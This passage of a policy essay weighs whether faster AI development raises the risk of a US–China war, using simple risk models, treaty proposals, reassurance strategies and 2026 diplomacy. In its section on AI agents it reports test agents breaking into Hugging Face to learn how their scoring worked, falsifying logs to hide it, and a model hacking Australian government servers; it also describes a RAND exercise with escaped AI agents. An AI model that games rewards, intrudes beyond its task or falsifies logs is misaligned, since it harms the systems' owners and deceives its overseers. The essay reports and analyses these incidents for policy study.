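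Kreps and Brundage both fear that governments will act on poor information. Kreps expects speed to end the uncertainty sooner, while Brundage expects it to force decisions before anyone can resolve the uncertainty.

### The dispute in numbers

A simple model makes the disagreement precise. Let h be the yearly risk of a war caused by competition over AI, and T the number of years the dangerous period lasts. If h is constant, the chance of avoiding such a war throughout the period is exp(−hT), so the total risk is 1 − exp(−hT).

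Suppose that at an unhurried pace the period lasts 10 years and the risk of war is 1% a year. The total risk is about 9.5%. A crash effort cuts the period to 4 years but raises the yearly risk. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the total falls to about 7.7%. If it triples to 3%, the total rises to about 11.3%. The two paths are equally risky when the yearly risk under the crash effort is 2.5%, because 2.5% times 4 years equals 1% times 10 years. Speed lowers the total risk only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

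The two writers also start from very different values of T, so they could both be right about the effects they describe. At a constant war risk of 1% a year, shortening Kreps's wait from 30 years to 15 would cut the total risk from 26% to 14%. If AGI is 4 years away, halving the wait would cut it from 3.9% to 2%. Someone who shares Brundage's forecast would therefore gain little from haste, even if Kreps is right about the dangers of uncertainty.

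A constant yearly risk is unrealistic, though, because leaders are more likely to panic when a rival seems about to pull ahead than when everyone is a decade from AGI. Suppose the ten-year path has eight quiet years at 0.25% and two critical years at 4%, which again gives a total risk of 9.5%. A faster path that skips six of the quiet years and leaves the critical ones unchanged has a total risk of 8.1%, so it cuts the waiting time by 60% but the risk by only about a seventh. If haste also raised the risk in the critical years from 4% to 4.75%, that reduction would disappear.

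### Evidence on the length of the period and the yearly risk

Forecasts of AGI do little to pin down T, since Brundage's date is the end of 2027 and Kreps's window runs from about 2040 to 2055. It is also unclear how much a government can shorten the wait by trying harder. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If so much extra computing power produces such a small lead, a crash programme might not bring AGI forward by many years. But Chinese companies have relied on American help, so the gap might be wider if each country had to work alone.

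The evidence on h is thinner still, because there has never been a war over AI. No two nuclear great powers have fought a full-scale war since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949. If the yearly risk of one had been 1%, the chance of 77 years without such a war would have been 46%. At 2% it would have been 21%, and at 3% about 10%. The record slightly favours the lower figures, but we can't tell from it whether a fast race would double or triple the risk, because AI played no part in nearly all of those years.

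Whether speed raises h depends largely on how leaders would react to a rival's progress. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would launch a preventive attack: leaders may not believe in superintelligence, nuclear weapons deter attacks, and a programme is hard to destroy. But they think that visible self-improvement by a rival's AI could provoke one.

Speed affects only some of these reasons. Nuclear weapons deter an attack whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and a rival's computers are hard to destroy in either case. But speed does affect how long leaders disbelieve in superintelligence. Slow progress gives them years to take it seriously, which could make them more willing to attack but also gives them time to negotiate. With fast progress, they might still be sceptical when it was too late to act, or they might go from scepticism to alarm within weeks. Speed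 matters most if there is a visible burst of self-improvement, because that kind of sudden power shift can break a bargain. James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, still finds it plausible that a shorter timeline would cause more panic.

Fast AI progress has not yet led both sides into an intense rivalry. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they take Washington's repeated loosening of its chip controls as a sign that even the American government has not raced consistently. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American actors have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. If that is right, h may have stayed low while AI improved quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that the story could still push China into a race, and the last stage before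 AGI may be much more dangerous than anything so far.

The openness that Kreps's argument depends on exists only in part. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, so American officials can study them in detail. But in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer says China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that Beijing would withhold information after a major AI security incident.

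### If the danger outlasts AGI

In the model so far, the danger ends when AGI arrives. Kreps thinks AGI would help leaders understand each other, which is some reason to expect the risk to fall then. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that states may fight to protect a monopoly on AGI, the arrival of AGI could begin a new dangerous period.

The table shows how this changes the comparison over 20 years. The slow path has a 1% yearly risk of war for the 10 years before AGI, and the fast path has a 2% yearly risk for 4 years. After AGI, the yearly risk is the same on both paths.

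| Yearly risk after AGI | Total risk, slow path | Total risk, fast path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.5% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 18.1% | 21.3% |

The fast path spends six more of the 20 years in the world after AGI, so with these numbers it is safer only if the yearly risk of war after AGI is below a third of one per cent. If AGI made war less likely than it would have been without any AI competition, reaching AGI early would bring a further benefit. The claim that speed shortens the danger therefore depends on what the world after AGI is like, and the evidence is weakest there.

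Slowness can be dangerous over a long enough time. Rendall and colleagues remark that nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run, however well it has worked until now. Under the formula, a 1% annual chance of war becomes a 63% chance over a century and keeps rising towards certainty. But shortening a dangerous period helps only if something safer follows it. Inventing better warheads sooner would not reduce the risk of nuclear war, and developing AI sooner would help only if AI, unlike better warheads, made the world safer.

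### Whether a large lead buys safety

Some people think the gap between competitors matters more than the pace. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a close race would be the most dangerous. If the United States led China by only two months, it would have to rush through the intelligence explosion without stopping to check its AI, while both sides invented weapons that repeatedly upset nuclear deterrence. With a two-year lead, it could use some of that time for safety, for example by spending an extra six months on it. He thinks treaties would fail because a state could too easily break one and race ahead. Instead, he wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he thinks it did with nuclear technology.

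Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, similarly thinks the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first (GZERO Media, *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*). The publisher describes *The Bitter Struggle* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026) as arguing that democracies must not lose this contest, though they will have to trade speed against caution. GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* reports that Buchanan is less willing to let China go first because he thinks it may be dangerously overconfident about controlling its AI.

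The United States can widen its lead without bringing AGI any sooner by slowing China down, as Buchanan helped it try to do through limits on chip exports. So the argument gives only limited support to people who want faster AI for humanitarian reasons. A summary of his interview in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* adds that an advantage in computing power gives the United States time but doesn't make it safe, and that the advantage will disappear unless the country builds power supplies, enforces its controls and puts AI to use in government.

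The United States' present lead over China is too small for Aschenbrenner's plan. If China is six and a half months behind, a six-month pause for safety would leave the United States about two weeks ahead. Leaders might also refuse to use their lead for a pause, however large it was. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". A government that believes this will find it very hard to pause for six months.

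Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner also skipped over the most dangerous step. He seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. They call this a tall order, and doubt that Washington would use its lead for safety. The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. The nuclear comparison also gives Aschenbrenner's argument little support, since the United States was far ahead of China in 1964 and still didn't stop it from building the bomb.

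A large lead would give the leader less reason to neglect safety, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack before the lead became decisive, as in the Manhattan trap. Aschenbrenner himself expects superintelligence to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces. A Chinese leader who believed him would have little reason to wait while the United States got two years ahead, even if the Americans meant to spend the time on safety.

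### When AI agents break into foreign systems

Several incidents in 2026 partly test Brundage's claim that haste will cause dangerous accidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which studies what AI systems can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Rendall and colleagues cite that investigation as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward.

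During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the breach happened in June. Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems carrying out hostile acts that no politician had ordered.

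Hostile acts without a political decision happened before AI. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and President Kennedy chose not to retaliate. With AI, such acts could happen often, and without anyone intending them.

The incidents support Brundage's view that developers cannot reliably control their systems. They don't show that haste was to blame, since a company that took twice as long might still have missed the fault. As far as the public knows, the Australian breach caused no serious dispute between states. Australia is an American ally with no reason to suspect the United States of preparing an attack.

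Suppose the same agent had entered a Chinese defence ministry network during a large military exercise around Taiwan. OpenAI could explain that its agent had escaped from a test, but it would offer the same explanation if American intelligence had asked for the break-in. Chinese investigators would want to see the company's records, and the company would not want to show a rival how its best models worked. If the explanation came three months after the break-in, it would look like a cover story. Once real accidents are common, a government can also pass off a deliberate attack as one, and its victims will have more reason to doubt that the next real accident was an accident.

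For an incident like this to lead to war, it would probably have to do serious damage, the victim would have to blame a rival state, and the rival would have to fail to prove its innocence in time. Each step is unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI agents break into foreign government systems ten times a year. One break-in in twenty does serious harm, the victim wrongly blames a rival in a tenth of those cases, and one in fifty of the resulting crises ends in war. The risk of war from such incidents would then be 0.1% a year.

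If haste tripled the number of break-ins and doubled the chance of wrong blame, the risk would be 0.6% a year. In the earlier example, where a crash effort with a 2% yearly risk was safer than a slow path, the extra half a percentage point would raise the yearly risk to 2.5% and cancel the whole advantage. So rogue agents could matter even if they very rarely start wars. This effect might shrink if companies learned to contain their agents, which they would have a strong reason to do after a few public embarrassments.

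### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A RAND exercise examined the step at which a victim decides whom to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs, starting in spring 2025, of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The players included serving and former officials, RAND analysts and outside experts.

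At the start of the game, a cyberattack had struck cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had hit other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the players advised the president, the game jumped ahead a week. They learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems, even taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

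The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to secure networks and stop the agents from spreading. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China for urgent help.

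Fear of further attacks made the players more willing to act aggressively before they knew who was responsible. They also found steps that made sense regardless, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They wanted better tools for tracing an AI agent to its owner and for telling an accident from an attack, as well as a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. Much of the expertise they needed was in AI companies, so the government might have to rely on the firm whose agent had escaped.

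This supports part of Brundage's argument, since an accident with AI could push American officials towards a confrontation with China if they blamed the wrong attacker. Speed would make that mistake more likely if companies released new agents faster than investigators learned to trace them. But Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what officials would need in a crisis, and they ran it only four times, changing the scenario slightly between runs. The players discussed what they would do if China were guilty, which is very different from ordering an attack on a nuclear power. All of them played Americans, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would react if American forces moved towards Taiwan over an attack that China had not made.

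## Proposals to lower the risk: an enforced halt, reassurance and US–China talks

If speed makes war more likely, slowing down is the simplest remedy, but governments might have to impose a slowdown on one another by force, which could itself start a war. Some other ways of making war less likely would not slow AI. The proposals differ mainly in how long they would delay AI and how much cooperation they need from a rival that may refuse.

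### Slowing down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic promised to bring in the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, but took no other step alone.

The usual objection to slowing alone is that China would take the lead. President Trump had long insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China win, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve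 humans, Bessent says*). Some people who want AI development to stop altogether partly agree with the objection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

The lead would disappear more slowly if the United States slowed down rather than stopped. If it worked at three quarters of its present pace while China kept its current pace, a six-month lead would last two years. It might last longer, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy.

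If the United States slowed down alone, the effect on the risk of war would be uncertain. A smaller American lead would give Beijing less to fear, which could lower the risk if Katzke and Futerman are right about why a rival might attack. It would also frighten Washington, and anyone who thinks a large lead gives more time for safety would count it as a serious loss. Slowing alone requires nothing from China, and the delay would probably be short, since a government that saw its lead vanishing would likely speed up again.

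An agreement between the United States and China would hold longer, but Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want an agreement that covers every country and a way to enforce it.

### A halt by treaty

In November 2025, Scher and his co-authors at MIRI published the draft text of a treaty. Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and to stop anyone on its territory from developing it. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so members would also give up work that leads towards it. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

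The draft's main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

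Inspectors would enforce the limit by monitoring the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so even running nonstop they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They could reach 10^22 in about a week, so small violations would be easier to hide. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and members would track new chips from the factory.

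Limits on chips would not be enough, because algorithms also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match R1 within the 10^24 limit after about 15 months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Members would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues think these checks are practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

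The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would start with just the two of them and decide by consensus. A technical body would handle inspections and propose changes to the limits.

This proposal would cause the longest delay of any. Its proponents admit that it would forgo beneficial AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Patients would still benefit from what doctors and researchers could do with existing models and specialised tools, but cures that depend on far more capable AI might come decades later.

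### Whether the threat of force would prevent war

Inspectors can catch a country that cheats in secret, but cannot stop one that breaks the rules openly or never joined. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against such a country, and cut off its supply of AI chips and the equipment for making them. If that failed, they could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Article XII of the draft, on "Protective Actions", allows force as a last resort, so a government that refused to stop could face airstrikes on its data centres. Another article sets up a dispute process meant to avoid unnecessary Protective Actions.

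The threat resembles MAIM, but a limit on chips and computation would be a much clearer red line, and the two strongest states would have agreed on it beforehand. A halt that held would also remove the main motive for a preventive attack, because neither side would expect the other to gain a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues count war among the dangers a halt would reduce, because they think advanced AI might undermine nuclear deterrence and give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

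The history of nuclear weapons suggests how enforcement could go wrong. Scher and colleagues borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, North Korea left it, and all four built bombs. Other governments mostly tolerated this. India dropped its plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant, and the United States made a deal with North Korea in 1994 instead of attacking. An AI agreement that could not tolerate a single failure would push its members towards the kind of attack those governments thought too dangerous. But they might face that choice less often, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, which a country outside the agreement could find harder to get than uranium.

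Members might also have to decide quickly. The draft leaves existing data centres running under inspection. If a government expelled the inspectors from a centre with 100,000 H100s, the centre could in theory pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours and finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months. Real training is slower, and nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce something dangerous. Still, other members might have only weeks to choose between attacking and betting that the project would fail. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and note that scrapping the chips and the factories could stretch the warning time to a decade or more. They chose a more permissive agreement that keeps the benefits of existing AI and would be politically easier to accept.

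The Executive Council would also be of little use if the United States or China cheated, since either could block a decision. The other country would have to rely on its own spies and armed forces, much as it would under MAIM.

An example with invented numbers shows how the threat of force could either reduce or increase the danger. Suppose that without the threat, four countries would start forbidden projects over a decade, and each project would have a 2% chance of leading to war because frightened rivals might attack anyway. The expected number of wars is 0.08. If the threat deters three of the four but raises the chance of war over the remaining project to 5%, the expected number falls to 0.05. If it raises that chance to 10%, the expected number rises to 0.10. The result depends heavily on which country is left. A government with no nuclear weapons might back down after one raid, but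 Russia might not.

Scher and colleagues reply that the danger of superintelligence is far greater. They consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and think a race would be riskier than even a flawed halt. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce it, would keep rogue states from succeeding. Their reply is persuasive if, as they suppose for the sake of argument, superintelligence has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. But they are arguing that enforcement is worth a war, and someone who puts the chance of extinction far below 1% could reasonably see enforcement as the most dangerous part of the plan.

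A halt that both Washington and Beijing wanted would probably reduce the risk of war between them, which matters most because that war could kill the most people. But the halt would probably increase the risk of smaller wars against countries that refused to join.

The agreement also requires more of China than any other proposal does. China would have to admit inspectors to its data centres, let them question its scientists, and believe that the United States was not hiding chips of its own. In return, the United States would give up its technological lead. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China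 leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

### Reassurance without a halt

Patell and Guest propose a strategy of restraint for the United States if it goes ahead with powerful AI. It would decide not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if its AI made that easy. The hard part is convincing those countries that it means this.

A promise alone proves little, because a state that intended to break it would make the same promise. A costly signal is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice that an aggressive state would be less willing to make. A government that mobilises its troops in a crisis, for instance, shows that it cares about the outcome, because mobilising is expensive. A government can also tie its hands by making a public commitment that it could not break without damaging its reputation.

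Patell and Guest think that powerful AI makes such signals much weaker, partly because of what they call the power-shift problem. A penalty that restrains a country today may mean little once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Suppose the United States deposited $300 billion with a neutral country and agreed to forfeit the money if it ever tried to overthrow the Chinese government. That is about 1% of annual American output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the deposit would be only 0.1% of annual output. A government that secretly planned to dominate the world could pay the deposit, wait until the economy had grown, and then accept the loss.

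Damage to America's reputation might not be enough of a penalty either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state that dominated everyone else would have little to fear from them.

The type-shift problem is that a country's intentions can change. President Barack Obama's government made a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. A single leader can also change his mind. Before his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026), but in November he announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails". He became more cautious, but Beijing has no assurance that his next change will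 be in the same direction. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect American leaders to grow more aggressive as they get closer to dominance.

They therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals even if its leaders later wanted to. For example, if the United States helped China protect its nuclear missile submarines, a future president could not count on disarming China. The measures in their paper include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into specifications for AI models' behavior, and using hardware to keep AI from gaining certain capabilities. Some of the most effective measures would need technology that does not yet exist.

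The United States would also have to reassure rivals about its companies. When AlphaGo, a program from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the win as a sign of American state power.

Patell and Guest think restraint is more promising if the rival is unsure about the danger. Chinese leaders may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one to destroy them. Suppose they put the chances of these at 50%, 60% and 50%, which multiply to a 15% chance of being destroyed. If they count being destroyed as a loss of 100 and a successful attack on American AI as a loss of 12, waiting has an expected loss of 15, so attacking looks slightly better. If American reassurance cuts the last chance from 50% to 30%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 9, and waiting is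 better. But if Chinese leaders are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, which is when the danger of war is greatest, the same reassurance only cuts the expected loss from 50 to 30, and they attack anyway.

Such measures would cause little or no delay, since the United States could keep developing AI at full speed, although some limits on what its systems may do could slow particular uses. Reassurance doesn't require a signed agreement with China, but Chinese leaders have to notice the measures and find them convincing. Critics might call this a concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit from avoiding a war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a war.

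### Making an attack pointless

While Patell and Guest want to convince China that American AI will not destroy it, Mazarr wants each country to be confident that the other will not attack its AI. Under his proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to disrupt each other's progress in AI. They could also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon. The United States would spy more on foreign AI programmes and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind.

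Mazarr puts most weight on resilience, which means protecting data centres, greatly improving cybersecurity and preparing society to function when important systems fail. He wants to reproduce what he regards as the true source of nuclear peace, each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after an attack. He also expects the first serious emergencies to come from terrorists or from AI that escapes control, and bombing the other country's data centres would not solve those.

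The "AGI Rideout" strategy, from Mazarr's RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller, is similar. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The United States would try to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, and keep as many options open as possible. Frelinger and Mueller say the strategy is not meant to win the race or restrict its pace.

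The earlier example of Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI company shows how resilience can help. They attacked on a 40% suspicion because they thought an attack had a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous project, which made their expected loss 36 if they attacked and 40 if they waited. If dispersed data centres and backups cut the chance of success to 20%, the expected loss from attacking rises to 20 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 52, so China does better to wait. The same is true for any chance of success below 50%.

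But resilience does not make American AI less frightening to China. If China could no longer hope to sabotage American data centres, it might target Taiwan's chip factories instead, which are much closer and which the United States cannot disperse quickly. American defences against AI-enabled weapons could also weaken China's ability to retaliate, which would alarm it further. If both countries keep investing to avoid falling behind, they are still racing, though perhaps with less fear.

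Resilience needs nothing from the rival, so the United States could start at once. It involves no deliberate delay, but money and engineers used to protect AI can't be used to improve it. Politics could hinder dispersal. KJZZ reported that on 20 November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. That would keep the data centres on American soil, where an attack would risk nuclear retaliation, but it would also limit where companies could put backups.

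### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomats have started with talks, a far more modest step than a halt. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September officials from the two countries held talks on AI, although Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

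Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced that the two governments would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue".

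The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what information the governments would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

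On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement. China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

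The understanding could reduce the danger of a flash war between automated weapons. It goes further than the one between Xi and President Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even an inspector in the command post might not be able to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or simply pressed a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice.

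Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. He gave no details or timetable when he announced them on 20 November. The Chinese account promises more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. By the end of November there was no public sign that the incident channel was working. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

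### How far this resembles Cold War crisis channels

The incident channel is mainly for reporting accidents, so it is closer to a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union than to the hotline they set up in 1963, which connected leaders during a crisis. In the 1971 agreement, the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Washington and Beijing also have the advantage of starting before a disaster, which the superpowers did not.

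Nuclear accidents were easier to report, because each government owned its weapons and would probably know if one went missing. With AI, a company would usually learn of an accident before its government did. Triolo says that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Even an honest company might get the facts wrong if its AI hid them, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to do by falsifying logs.

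If the channel worked, it could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In the earlier example of escaped AI agents, haste raised the yearly risk of war from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the channel halved the number of times a victim wrongly blamed a rival, the 0.6% would fall to 0.3%. Nobody would have to slow down, so the channel would not delay any medicines.

It would do much less about the commitment problem. An American official can call Beijing to explain that a break-in was an accident, but cannot guarantee how the United States would behave with a decisive lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation on AI is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Rivalry over chips could also disrupt the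 talks, since China threatened countermeasures against the November rule and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

The channel also depends on both governments using it when they are angry. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before an emergency. Officials who already spoke every month about small incidents might find it easier to talk in a crisis.

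## How many people a war would kill, and how likely one is

The humanitarian value of a crisis channel or an enforced halt depends on the likelihood and death toll of the war it might prevent. Both numbers are very uncertain, but records of past wars and forecasters' estimates help to narrow them.

### From a limited strike to a world war

An attack on a single site may kill very few people, as at Osirak, where eleven died, but the toll can rise steeply if the attacked country fights back, as Iran did in 2026.

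Most wars between states are fairly small, but a few are enormous. In the Correlates of War data, which political scientists use most often, a conflict counts as a war once it has caused 1,000 battle deaths. The median war between states since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). The average for the 38 such wars since 1946 is much higher, at 93,334, mostly because of a few large wars. The Second World War caused 16.6 million battle deaths, nearly five times as many as those 38 wars combined. Including civilians, it killed about 80 million people.

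The death toll of a conventional war between the United States and China could fall almost anywhere in this range. The war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan implied about 14,200 military deaths, but it covered only the first battle. If neither side accepted the result and both kept building ships and missiles for years, the toll could reach the millions.

A war's final size is hard to predict from its first weeks. Clauset and his co-authors examined yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and found that deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next as to fall by the same factor. Civil wars tended to calm down once they had become very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The evidence on wars between states is thin, since only 18 of them lasted long enough to show a change from one year to the next.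 Still, a government that plans a small strike on a data centre cannot assume that the resulting war will stay small.

### Deaths that battle counts leave out

Counts of battle deaths leave out most of the civilians a war kills. Some die by violence, and others die later because the war has cut off food, clean water, medicine or work. Researchers call these later deaths indirect deaths, and usually estimate them by comparing the death rate during a war with the rate expected in peacetime.

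Suppose a country of 10 million people normally loses 8 people per thousand each year, and the rate rises to 12 during a war. The war then causes 40,000 extra deaths a year. If violence accounts for 10,000 of them, the other 30,000 are indirect, or three for each violent death. But if the peacetime rate was really 7 per thousand, the war caused 50,000 extra deaths a year, and the ratio is four to one. Countries at war often have poor records, so small errors like this are common and can change the estimated death toll by tens of thousands.

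In 2008 the Geneva Declaration, an international initiative on armed violence, reported that most recent wars with good data had caused between three and fifteen indirect deaths for each violent one. It suggested four as a reasonable average, and many researchers have used that figure since. The ratio can be lower. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war in Yemen had killed 377,000 people by the end of 2021, nearly 60% of them indirectly, or about 1.5 indirect deaths for each violent one.

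If a war causes four indirect deaths for each violent one, 100,000 violent deaths mean 500,000 deaths in all. That ratio comes mainly from long wars in poor countries, where a damaged clinic may have been the only one for miles. Taiwan, Japan and the United States have more doctors and larger stocks of food, so the ratio there might be lower. But a war between the two largest economies would disrupt trade in fuel, grain and fertiliser, and could kill people in poor countries that took no part in it, whose deaths would not be included in a count limited to the war zone.

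The ratio also should not be applied to a total that already includes civilians. The 80 million deaths of the Second World War include those from genocide, bombing and famine, so multiplying them by five would count many of the dead twice.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons kill directly through blast, fire and radiation, but they might kill far more people through hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, and the resulting cold would ruin harvests.

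In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled six wars that produced between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. For each war, they estimated how much crop, fish and livestock production would fall and how many people each country could still feed. The table shows three of the six wars.

| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
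|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

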